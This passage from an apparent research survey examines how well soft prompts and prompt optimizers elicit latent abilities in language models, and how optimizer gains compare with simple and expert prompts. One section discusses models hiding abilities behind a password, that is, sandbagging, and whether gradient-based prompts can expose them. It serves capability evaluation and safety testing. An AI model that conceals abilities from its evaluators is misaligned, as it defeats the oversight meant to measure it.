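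A deeper model, trained on the same four tasks, could also combine skills. With a prefix, it reached 93% accuracy at sorting numbers and then adding one to each. But it scored only 1% at replacing each number with how often it appeared, a task unlike any in its training. A lack of trainable parameters doesn't fully explain this failure. In a related experiment, LoRA, a method that makes small changes to the weights, reached 92% accuracy on the counting task with exactly as many trainable parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

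These results support the view that prompts mostly elicit abilities the model already has. But the limit on attention strictly holds only within one layer. A prefix in the first layer changes the inputs to the second, so it can change the attention there. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they worked mainly with toy problems. In later work, they showed that some transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences when given a suitable prefix. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for this.

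*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) accepts the attention formula but disputes that fixed attention ratios explain why prefix-tuning performs badly. It argues instead that the prefix and input compete for attention, so a prefix that is short relative to the input tends to receive little attention and have little effect. If that is right, a 20-vector prompt might do little for an agent that works through a long transcript.

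In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues object that proofs of universal power usually rely on specially designed weights. They calculate that one such construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ units to memorize two short examples. They also prove that for any transformer, the number of examples a prompt can make it memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. For one-layer transformers, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset of two examples, sharing a token, that no prompt can make the model memorize. The objection about special design doesn't apply to Hsu and Lai's random weights, but a one-layer random network is still very different from a trained language model.

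Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a different theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treating a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model has been given. They trained a small transformer to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a prompt that would make it predict a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time. After $h$ heads in six flips, an ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of $(h+1)/8$ of being heads, which can be 12.5% or 25% but never 20%. So none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts was optimal, but a soft prompt of six vectors was.

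The soft prompt failed when the target was a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. The ideal predictor for this task considers only those two biases and starts by treating them as equally likely, but the model had trained on coins of every bias. Lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors didn't help, while LoRA and training all the weights both succeeded. So a soft prompt can select a task more precisely than text can, but it can't make a trained model act as every possible predictor.

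### How to tell the two apart

One control is to train the same kind of prompt on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Whatever that prompt achieves can't come from pretraining. When Zhong and colleagues did this with BERT, AutoPrompt got no facts right, but OptiPrompt still got some, mostly by finding the most common answer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a similar check with prefixes on a GPT-2 with random weights, which scored barely above always giving the most common answer.

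A low score on this control doesn't rule out that the prompt taught the model the task. Zhong and colleagues note that random networks are harder to optimize, so a prompt tuned on a trained model may learn more from the training data. Some tasks are also too simple for the control to be useful. Genewein and colleagues used a soft prompt to get an untrained transformer to predict coin flips almost optimally, including flips of the two-bias coin, on which the trained model had failed. The untrained transformer's predictions worsened quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning.

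In the chemistry example, an evaluator could also check for memorization by randomly assigning the training answers to the wrong problems and training a soft prompt on them. If the model then reproduces the shuffled answers, the prompt can hold enough to memorize them, and the evaluator should be suspicious of a high score on the real answers. Meyer and colleagues' theorem suggests that shorter prompts can memorize less, which supports Nordby's idea that success with one vector means more than success with a thousand. But the lookup-table example shows that even a single vector can hold a lot.

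The evaluator can also vary the amount of training data, for example from 16 problems to 160 and then 1,600. Sixteen yes-or-no labels carry at most 16 bits, which may be enough to identify the task but not to teach much chemistry. If the held-out score is already near its peak after 16 examples, the ability was probably there before training, although the questions may also contain some useful information. If the score keeps rising with thousands of examples, the training is more likely to have taught the ability, but slow optimization could produce the same curve. Nordby varied the length of the prompt and kept the training budget for each task the same, so the chess result doesn't distinguish these explanations.

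Lester and colleagues also trained soft prompts on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions from other sources. On textbook questions, the prompts scored 66.8, compared with 54.3 for a model with all its weights trained on the same Wikipedia questions. The prompts beat that model on four of the six outside datasets and did slightly worse on the other two. A prompt that had mainly stored quirks of the Wikipedia questions should have done worse on textbook questions.

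### Can a model hide an ability from gradient descent?

A model trying to conceal an ability might ignore every text prompt an evaluator wrote. Nordby argues that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts", because gradient descent was able to train it.

This claim is too strong. The original training changed the weights, but a soft prompt changes only the input. Following a gradient also isn't guaranteed to lead to the ability, even when the gradient can be computed. Suppose a model uses an ability only when the input contains a certain password. Training could build this behavior because the training data included the password. But if a soft prompt starts far from the password, the gradient may give almost no information about which way to move it.

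Optimization can also fail when a model's abilities haven't been deliberately hidden. Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts on T5 models that had been trained only to fill in gaps in text. Three of the five model sizes did worse than the smallest, often scoring 0% on a task because they never produced a valid answer label. The results barely changed over three runs, so repeating the experiment wouldn't have exposed the problem. After the models received some further training in continuing ordinary text, soft prompts worked reliably at every size.

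Nordby's repetition results include a similar failure. With 16 vectors, Pythia 410M had a loss of 1.40 on a five-token string but 0.557 on a nine-token string, which should have been harder. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and thinks that better settings and more compute would have fixed it. However, an evaluator looking for an unknown ability would have no such comparison and might conclude from the poor result that the model lacks the ability.

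Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. That was a reasonable conclusion for their toy models, whose training they controlled. For a large model, the evaluator would first need to show that the same procedure can recover abilities the model is known to have. Models with deliberately hidden abilities, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, would be a good test.

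### Access, larger models and reading the prompt

Training a soft prompt requires white-box access and a way to feed vectors directly into the model. Nordby sees this as an advantage for safety work, because publishing a soft prompt that unlocks dangerous behavior wouldn't help people who can use the model only through text.

A soft prompt is also tied to the model it was trained on. One made for Llama 3.1 8B consists of vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it doesn't fit Pythia 160M, whose vectors have 768. It does fit the largest T5 model, which has the same width as Llama, but the two models learned their embeddings separately, so there is no reason to expect the same vector to have the same effect. Genewein and colleagues leave transfer between models as an open question. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) cites earlier studies that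 found notable transfer across models and tasks. Without such transfer, an evaluator has to train a new soft prompt for every model, whereas a text prompt can be tried on another model immediately.

Nordby's largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how conditional distance behaves in the much larger models that safety evaluators care about. Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat text optimizers such as Promptbreeder on frontier models, given enough training data, but they are extrapolating from experiments on coin flips.

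Another problem is that nobody can read a soft prompt, and recent work on an 8-billion-parameter model addresses this. The obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to look up the words whose embeddings are closest to each of its vectors. Lester and colleagues found clusters of related words this way, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and often the names of the possible answers, but the sequence as a whole made little sense. Other researchers found that the nearest words can be misleading or even contradict the task.

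Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. They trained soft prompts for hundreds of language tasks and taught the translator to produce each task's written instructions from its soft prompt. On new tasks, using the translation as an ordinary prompt kept an average of 32% of the soft prompt's performance. A second translator, for classification tasks, recovered 80% of the category names. For a soft prompt trained to sort sentences by musical instrument, it listed all five instruments in the task, plus the harp, cello and banjo, which were not in the task.

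The missing 68% could include abilities that are hard to put into words, but it could also come from translation errors. The translator also learned from descriptions of what each task requires, not of how the soft prompt gets the model to do it. If a soft prompt had raised the score by pushing the model towards common answers, its translation could still describe the task well.

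## How much do optimized prompts add over hand-written ones?

An optimizer's gain depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, OPRO's best instruction scored 8 points higher than "Let's think step by step" and 46 points higher than using no instruction.

Reports of optimizer gains often mix three baselines. A *bare benchmark prompt* is the fixed wording that a benchmark gives to every model. A *step-by-step prompt* adds a standard request to reason before answering, which takes a person a few seconds to write. An *expert prompt* is one that a skilled person has tuned for the task, perhaps over many hours. A developer or evaluator deciding whether to run an optimizer should compare the optimized prompt with the best prompt they would otherwise use, which is seldom the bare benchmark prompt.

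### Bare prompts and step-by-step prompts

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmarking framework from Stanford, tests every model with the same simple prompt. Its designers wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". Aali and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the scores. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice and short reasoning tasks in medicine and general subjects, with five kinds of prompt:

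- HELM's own prompt
- DSPy's plain `Predict` template, with no request to reason
- DSPy's `ChainOfThought` template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning
- a `ChainOfThought` prompt with demonstrations chosen by BFRS
- a `ChainOfThought` prompt with instructions and demonstrations tuned by MIPROv2

HELM's prompt averaged 61.4% across models and benchmarks. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the average by 4.8 points to 66.2%, and optimizing the prompt raised it by only another 0.1 points to 66.3%.

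The study's headline figure is higher, at about 6 points. It compares HELM's prompt with whichever method scored best for each model on the test questions, so it is itself a best case. The results on MedBullets, a set of medical exam questions, show how this choice raises the figure. The token counts are averages over all seven benchmarks:

| Prompt | Average MedBullets score of the six models | Tokens added to each question |
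|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 63.8 | 0 |
| `Predict` | 65.0 | 138 |
| `ChainOfThought` | 69.1 | 164 |
| BFRS | 69.4 | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 68.8 | 1,816 |
| Best of these for each model | 70.1 | varies |

Picking the best prompt for each model gains 6.3 points, but no single method gains more than 5.6. Some models may do better with one method than another. However, each model's score has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way, so some of the prompts picked as best probably scored highest by chance.

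Aali and colleagues also tested the effect of asking the model to reason, using a benchmark of medical calculations. They removed this request from the optimized prompts but kept the same instructions and demonstrations. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% across HELM's prompt and the two prompts with the request removed, and 26.8% across the three prompts that asked for reasoning. Its scores on those three were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the corresponding averages were 8.7% and 21.7%.

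Qwen3 4B also gained the most overall of the six models. OpenAI's o3 Mini gained very little, probably because it already reasons before answering. Many newer models do the same, so a step-by-step prompt would probably add less than 4.8 points for them.

Because some models gained more than others, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Even where the order stayed the same, the gaps between models could shrink. On MedBullets, the gap between two of the models narrowed from 6.2 points with HELM's prompt to 0.3 with the step-by-step prompt.

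In another comparison, Qwen3 4B with a MIPROv2 prompt slightly beat the 78.4% that HELM's public leaderboard gives for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. This comparison favors Qwen3 4B because only its prompt had been optimized, and DeepSeek-R1 might also have improved with an optimized prompt.

Aali and colleagues ran each optimizer once per model and benchmark, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between optimizer runs. They also capped answers at fewer than 200 tokens. Optimizers might help more on longer tasks, where an instruction can guide more decisions.

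### Optimizing the prompt for each model

A ranking based on one fixed prompt could lead a company to choose the wrong model if it plans to tune the prompt afterwards. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend optimizing the prompt for each model before comparing the models. The researchers, most of them at the software company SAP, tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five internal business tasks. They used TextGrad to rewrite the instructions, with GPT-4o as the critic. They published the same results again in 2026.

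Two of the eight tasks don't give usable evidence about held-out gains. For MMLU, the published scores after optimization are identical to those for GSM8K, apparently because of a copying error. For a database-query task, the test set contained all 56 available items, even though the search had used 54 items for training and validation. These are the five-model averages for the other six:

| Task | Test items | Before | After | Largest gain for one model |
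|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 11.7 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 500 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 30.4 |
| Classifying user requests | 158 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 1.9 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 73.8 | 80.3 | 12.3 |
| Answering as a consultant | 74 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 10.8 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 48.5 |

The average gain over the 30 combinations of model and task is 5.9 points, but the median is only 2.5. Four scores fell and three didn't change. Two very large gains account for 45% of the total improvement.

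Both gains seem to come from fixing a prompt that had failed badly. One model's data-extraction score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, but with the original prompt it had sometimes returned "null" instead of the requested values. The other model went from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA, where the scorer accepted a letter only if it followed "Answer:". With the original prompt, many of its answers may have been correct but in the wrong format.

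Formatting also mattered on GSM8K, where the original prompt already asked for step-by-step solutions. In one problem, a model correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but its last sentence ended with "after 10 years". The scorer took the last number in the response, 10, as the answer. The optimized instruction fixed this error by telling the model to highlight its answer at the end. A better scorer would have fixed it too, so this part of the gain doesn't show better mathematical ability.

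Sadjoli and colleagues also tried adding randomly chosen examples to the original prompts. This raised the GSM8K average from 82.3% to 90.5%, a larger gain than TextGrad's. Using MIPRO to optimize the instructions and examples together gave 88.9%. On OpenbookQA, the average was 96.8% with random examples and 94.9% with MIPRO. MIPRO helped some models but made others much worse. On GSM8K, one gained 4 points and another lost 10.

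To measure changes in the rankings, they used Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so 1 means the ranking didn't change and −1 means it completely reversed. Across all eight tasks, tau averaged 0.23 after TextGrad's changes. On the consultant task it was −0.4, which means that seven of the ten pairs of models swapped order. The model that had been first came last.

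Some of these changes are probably noise. OpenbookQA had a tau of −0.11, but four of the five models started within 2.4 points of each other, and each of their scores had a standard error of nearly a point. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each search only once, so another run might have produced a different ranking. Their results are good reason to distrust rankings based on one fixed prompt, but rankings based on one optimized prompt per model may not be reliable either.

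### A baseline worse than a constant answer

A large gain can mean little when the original prompt is very poor. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on LongevityBench, a benchmark about aging. With its reasoning mode off, the model scored 20.3%. Two GEPA searches that started from an empty prompt raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%, and the gain persisted on separate questions.

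However, always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. On the questions about mortality, the model answered "Yes", the most common right answer, in 16% of its readable responses before optimization and in at least 94% afterwards. The search may mainly have found a prompt that makes the model favor that answer. An evaluator who compared only the two prompts would have seen a 34-point gain and could have mistaken it for latent ability.

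### Prompts written by skilled people

There is much less evidence about expert prompts. One of the few direct comparisons is a case study in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques. An experienced prompt engineer spent about 20 hours, over 47 recorded steps, prompting a version of GPT-4 to find online posts whose writers felt trapped, which can be a warning sign of suicide. The engineer's best prompt had an F1 score of 0.53 on the development posts.

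DSPy's BFRS then ran for 16 iterations, starting from a definition of the feeling. Its best prompt scored 0.548 on 100 test posts, much better than the engineer's prompts. That prompt found 95% of the relevant posts, but only 39% of the posts it flagged were relevant.

The engineer's work shows how haphazard manual tuning can be. The best prompt included a professor's email about the project, which the engineer had accidentally pasted in twice. Deleting the second copy lowered the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.45. The prompt also told the model to flag a post only if the writer explicitly mentioned feeling trapped, which was a mistake because people often express the feeling indirectly.

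BFRS used neither the email nor the mistaken instruction. A person who had worked more closely with the specialists might have avoided the mistake and written a stronger prompt. The study covers one engineer, one task and one model, so it can't show that optimizers usually beat experts. *The Prompt Report* concludes that combining automated search with human revision worked best.

Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, compared hand-written and optimized prompts on five practical tasks. These are the results for four of them, with GPT-4o mini as the main target model:

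| Task | Test items | Hand-written prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting jailbreaks | 50 | 59.0% | 93.2% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 50 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Choosing which agent should act next | 21 | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| Finding contradictions in prompts | 13 | 46.2% | 64.0% |

The largest gain probably depends on an error in the hand-written prompt's reported accuracy of 59%. That prompt caught every jailbreak, and 72.4% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, as the researchers intended, those figures imply an accuracy of about 81%. An unoptimized DSPy program that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 82.9%, so the optimizer may have gained only about 10 to 12 points over either the hand-written prompt or the unoptimized program. Microsoft's content filter also blocked between two and eight of the prompts in each test,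 which makes the scores harder to compare.

The other three results are weak for different reasons. The code-writing baseline was a single line asking for an answer in code, so it wasn't an expert prompt. The gain in choosing the next agent is one more correct conversation out of 21. The contradiction scores come from only 13 items, so their standard errors are about 14 points.

The contradiction task does suggest that people can help. A shorter instruction that named the three types of contradiction scored 53.8% without optimization, more than the researchers' original long prompt. MIPROv2 raised this to 64.0%, and a modified version given the researchers' own advice about what to check reached 76.9%. These results are only suggestive because they come from 13 items, but they agree with the conclusion of *The Prompt Report*.

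On the fifth task, detecting faulty code, Lemos and colleagues started with a prompt that listed three kinds of mistake to look for. BFRS added demonstrations and raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 64% to 82%. When the search instead rewarded only the share of faulty code the model caught, accuracy reached just 70%, because the model still flagged too much correct code.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) found no gain in a larger comparison, *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-4o mini on 200 items from each of six datasets. Their own base prompts averaged 74.5%. After an optimizer rewrote these prompts based on the model's errors, they averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on whether the optimizer had 100, 200 or 300 examples.

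The search was small, with only three rounds and GPT-4o mini proposing its own prompts. It also had to preserve the output format, which probably kept it from adding step-by-step reasoning, since the base prompts generally asked for an answer with no explanation. The study shows that a small search can fail to improve a plain prompt. It doesn't show how optimizers compare with skilled prompt writers, because Krazius and colleagues didn't test a step-by-step prompt or one written by an outside expert.

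The researchers got higher scores by using the same examples as demonstrations. Putting 200 of them in the prompt gave an average of 77.8%. Retrieving the five most similar of 300 examples for each question gave 78.3%. They tested only the top scores on each dataset for significance and found no significant differences, so these gains are also uncertain.

Even within one paper, the result can depend on which hand-written prompt is the baseline. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) reports that DSPy reached 86.5% and beat manually tuned prompts. But in a separate test of demonstrations in the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 88.4% without any demonstrations.

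### Is the extra gain worth the cost?

On short-answer tasks, optimizers gain about 5 points over a bare prompt, but a step-by-step prompt gains nearly as much. The studies of expert prompts are too few and too small to give a typical gain.

Even the most expensive optimization run in the HELM study cost less than $10. Using the resulting prompt can cost much more, because its demonstrations add tokens to every question. A MIPROv2 prompt was about 1,650 tokens longer than the step-by-step prompt and scored about 0.1 points higher on average. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the extra length adds $1,650 per million questions.

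An optimizer also needs labelled examples and a scoring function, which take work to prepare. For the code-writing task, Lemos and colleagues first had a language model grade each answer against a reference solution. The grader gave zero to correct code that differed slightly from the reference, so they stopped showing it the reference and revised the grading criteria. A person tuning a prompt by hand also has to judge the answers, but can often start by reading a few.

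This may be one reason few teams use optimizers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the developers of 53 deployed agents. Developers had written the prompts entirely by hand for 34% of the agents and drafted them with help from a language model for another 45%. Only 9% used a prompt optimizer. In interviews, developers said they preferred methods that they could control and understand and that let them make changes quickly.

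Automation has a clearer advantage when an evaluator tests many models on many tasks. The HELM study had 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The engineer in *The Prompt Report* spent 20 hours tuning a prompt. At that rate, tuning prompts for all 42 combinations by hand would take 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Running one optimizer on all of them would cost less than $420.

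## Why does optimization often add nothing?

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often optimized prompts fail to beat the original. They tested six methods, including APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and ran each search three times. Of the 72 optimized prompts, 49% scored below the original.

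On one task, though, all six methods beat the original prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task raised the score, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks (65%) lowered it.

Zhang and colleagues explain that optimization succeeded on the one task because it rewarded an output format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. The search only had to find a prompt that elicited this format. The other tasks had no such format to find.

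The methods did even worse on Nova Lite, a small Amazon model:

| Task | Original prompt | Range of the six optimized prompts | Methods that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 80.4 | 80.2–81.9 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | 69.1–72.8 | 1 |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 64.6 | 60.2–65.6 | 1 |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 73.5 | 71.8–73.9 | 1 |

The researchers' own method, one of the six, edits a prompt's role, task, constraints, examples and format separately, and penalizes candidates with erratic scores. It never beat the original prompt on Nova Lite.

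These results don't rule out better prompts. Each search had only 20 training questions, so the methods may have picked prompts that scored well by chance over better ones. Both target models were also mid-tier. The researchers arrived at the unused-format explanation after seeing the results, and only one of the four tasks supports it.

### Do the prompts in a pipeline interact?

Optimizers such as MIPROv2 tune a pipeline's prompts together on the assumption that they interact. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on two-step pipelines. They took ten prompts for each step, ran all 100 pairs on the same questions, and split the average score of each pair into parts:

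$$\text{score}_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the first prompt, $b_j$ is the effect of the second, and $c_{ij}$ is the interaction, which is what the pair gains or loses beyond those two effects. The test statistic $F$ compares the variation in $c_{ij}$ with the variation expected from noise, so it averages about 1 when there is no interaction. It was below 1 in every test. If the prompts don't interact, a developer can tune each step separately, which takes about 20 evaluations instead of 100.

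But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the prompts are independent. In an illustration from the paper, the interaction accounts for 2% of the variation in scores and the first prompt for only 0.6%. The interaction isn't significant because its 2% is spread over 81 independent comparisons, while the first prompt's 0.6% is spread over nine.

This makes the test poor at detecting one unusually good pair, even though finding such a pair is the main reason to search jointly. If one pair in the 100 beats the sum of its two effects by half the standard deviation of a single score, and the test uses 30 questions, the expected value of $F$ rises only from 1 to about 1.08.

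### Knowledge, length and format

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) looked for gains on stronger models that reason before they answer. On qwen3.8-flash, they tried GEPA, two versions of a search that edits a prompt's components, and ESPO, which chooses among rewrites by resampling their scores. None produced a significant gain. On a financial analysis task, GEPA added 0.002 to a score of about 0.67. With one of the component searches, which began by applying preset rules to the prompt, the score fell to about 0.13 in three runs.

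Yang and Li divide headroom into three types according to what the model is missing:

- *Knowledge headroom* comes from facts or skills the model lacks. On very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the original prompt and every alternative got two or three of 30 right.
- *Physical headroom* comes from limits on the input or output. When the researchers capped answers at 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15 and no search raised it.
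- *Protocol headroom* comes from formatting errors and misread instructions.

They conclude that prompt optimization can fix only the third type, so only that type is strictly headroom. The division is a useful checklist, but its boundaries are less firm than the paper suggests. A prompt can help with a length limit by asking for shorter answers, and Melcer and colleagues found optimizers producing that instruction. A cap of 150 tokens may be too tight for this to work.

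The knowledge type is also hard to identify from a failed search. A model may miss a science question because it doesn't know a fact, or because it makes a mistake in a calculation it knows how to do. Giving the model the relevant fact would help distinguish these two causes.

The searches used very small data splits, by default five development, eight validation and 20 test examples. Yang and Li treat differences within 0.01 as noise because repeated runs of one prompt on the same day varied by about 0.007. That measures how repeatable the score is on those 20 examples, but another 20 could give a quite different result. Their tests on public benchmarks were larger. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, five setups scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and a GEPA-style search rejected every rewrite in 28 attempts.

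The service running the model can also change during a study. One unchanged GPQA prompt scored 65.0% and 87.3% in two tests about two days apart, which Yang and Li attribute to a change by the provider. They also found a commercial gateway silently sending some requests to a different model. Either problem could create a large false gain or hide a real one, so they compared prompts on the same day and checked which model had answered each call.

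### When a prompt contains the grader's rules

GEPA raised the score on the financial task with OpenAI's gpt-6 from 0.704 to 0.844, although another part of the paper gives the new prompt's score as 0.891. The component search had found no room for improvement on this task, and ESPO kept the original prompt.

The new prompt required the model to write its summary in one of two templates and to list certain metrics by name. GEPA derived these rules from feedback that scored each part of the answer separately, and they closely matched the grader's rubric. When Yang and Li deleted the section containing them, the score fell from 0.844 to 0.809. They attribute about a quarter of the gain to reconstructing the rubric and the rest to better instructions, such as clearer accounting terms and a better order of calculation.

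The one-quarter figure is approximate because it comes from deleting one section of one prompt and testing on a small set, and the remaining instructions may also reflect the rubric. Learning the rubric can also be legitimate: if a task requires a certain template that the original prompt doesn't mention, adding the template corrects an unfair test. But the correction shows that the model can follow the template, and provides little evidence about its ability in finance.

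### Edits that help one task and hurt another

A search can also make a good prompt much worse. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard arithmetic problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. A plain seed prompt scored 62.4%, and a fixed prompt that asked for structured step-by-step work scored 70.0%. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%, and those from Singh's own optimizer, also called MAGE, averaged 46.4%.

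Singh blames overfitting, since a few similar failures among 30 problems can push a prompt towards a narrow strategy. But the seed prompt scored only about 33% on the training problems, and Singh doesn't explain why it did so much better on the test. In the one run with published training scores, GEPA raised the training score to 40%. If the scoring or setup differed between training and testing, some of the apparent collapse might not be real. Singh also used a reimplementation of GEPA with only three iterations, so the result is weak evidence of how the original method performs with a normal budget.

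On a different task, MAGE raised the share of transport requests for which a 1.5-billion-parameter phone assistant called the taxi-booking tool from 5% to 95%. The model could already use the tool but usually set an alarm instead, which seems similar to the unused format in the coin-flip study. However, all 20 requests called for the same tool, so a prompt to always book a taxi would have scored 100%.

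In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual prompt edits. Their main analysis covered 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy searches on five models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded what changed and how much accuracy rose or fell.

A simple comparison could mislead, because optimizers may add certain instructions only after a prompt has done badly. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the earlier prompt and its remaining room for improvement, among other things. They then gave more weight to unexpected edits. An edit with a 20% chance counts four times as much as one with an 80% chance. Four associations remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons:

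| Edit | Type of task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Asking for brief or simple answers | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Following a sequence of steps | −6.0 points |
| Encouraging the model to monitor its reasoning | Following a sequence of steps | +6.2 points |

If an edit helps some items and hurts others, its average effect can be close to zero. Gao and colleagues saw this among competition mathematics problems.

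The arithmetic result is the least certain of the four. Most of it comes from one dataset, where reminders were associated with a drop of 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 points on GSM8K. The arithmetic prompts also started at an average accuracy of 97%, so edits could lower accuracy far more than they could raise it. Across all the tasks, though, room for improvement barely correlated with the gain. The study is observational, and optimizers often make several edits at once, so it can't show that any one edit caused the change.

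### Have newer models absorbed the tricks?

One explanation for these null results is that developers have trained newer models to do by default what once took an optimized prompt. Many models now reason step by step without being told to, and they understand loosely worded instructions better. The revised version of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* argues that instruction training makes a model respond similarly to different wordings, so searching for a better wording gains less. In the OPRO experiments, scores varied less on text-bison than on PaLM 2-L, which fits this argument.

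Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three OpenAI models on GSM8K. On GPT-4o, a hand-written prompt with strict rules, including a ban on outside common sense, scored 97%, and a simple step-by-step prompt scored 93%. On GPT-5, the strict prompt scored 94.0% and the simple one 96.4%. Khan suggests that the rules prevented mistakes by the older model but made the newer one too literal. However, the GPT-4o comparison used only 100 problems, and the GPT-5 version label is dated October 2024, long before that model's release. *PRIME* (2026) also reports that smaller models gain more from structured prompts, and suggests that larger ones may have learned the same structure in training.

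There is also evidence against absorption. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on planning how to stack blocks. The original prompt scored about 5%, GEPA's prompt scored 50.8% and TextGrad's scored 51.5%. However, the model ran at its low reasoning setting, and the researchers chose benchmarks on which more reasoning helped a lot. The optimized prompts may have worked partly by restoring reasoning that the setting had reduced.

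*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that most of eight recent models improved on chess puzzles with at least one optimizer. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Some of the improvements may be due to luck, because a model counted as improved if any of several optimizers helped it. Some searches returned the original prompt.

Newer models also remain sensitive to bad prompts: GPT-5 Mini's performance collapsed under GEPA's trivia prompt. Absorption is a good explanation for why general advice such as "think step by step" adds less than it once did. But it can't eliminate every gain from optimization, because a model can't learn in training a format or grading rule that is specific to one task and missing from the prompt. A better test would run the same optimizer on the same unsaturated tasks with successive generations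 of models, which none of these studies did.

### A cheap test for headroom

Zhang and colleagues recommend a quick test before paying for a full search. It takes about ten minutes and costs about $5:

1. Generate 10 to 20 candidate prompts.
2. Score them and the original prompt on about 20 questions.
3. If the best candidate gains less than two points, keep the original prompt.
4. If it gains more, look for a format or structure that the model can produce but doesn't use by default, and consider a full search.

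The two-point threshold was fitted to the same four tasks it was meant to explain, so those tasks can't show how well it would work on other tasks.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, provides a partial check. Chen replaced GEPA's search with a simple APE-style one. The reported budgets work out to 20 candidates on most tasks, about the size of the headroom test. These are the test scores for GPT-4.1 mini:

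| Task | Original prompt | Best of about 20 candidates | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The small search found some headroom on every task, which supports the idea behind the test, but it didn't always find all the headroom. On HoVer, a simple search with as many rollouts as GEPA reached 54.7%. Because GEPA also gained on all six tasks, the results don't show whether a small gain predicts that a full search will fail.

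The test can easily show headroom that isn't there. With 20 questions scored right or wrong, one extra correct answer adds five points. If the original prompt and 15 candidates all have a true accuracy of 65%, and their results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one candidate will beat the original by five points or more. Using the same questions for every prompt and a finer scoring scale both lower that chance, but the evaluator should still check the winner on fresh questions. In Chen's study, the winning AIME prompt scored 80.0% on its 15 validation problems and 48.0% on the test set.

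The test can also miss real room for improvement. Gao and colleagues sampled 16 prompts for AIME problems and found that the differences between them were small compared with the noise in the model's answers. A quick test would probably have shown no reliable difference, but by searching on two well-chosen problems, they found a prompt that raised the score by seven points.

### What a null result shows about latent ability

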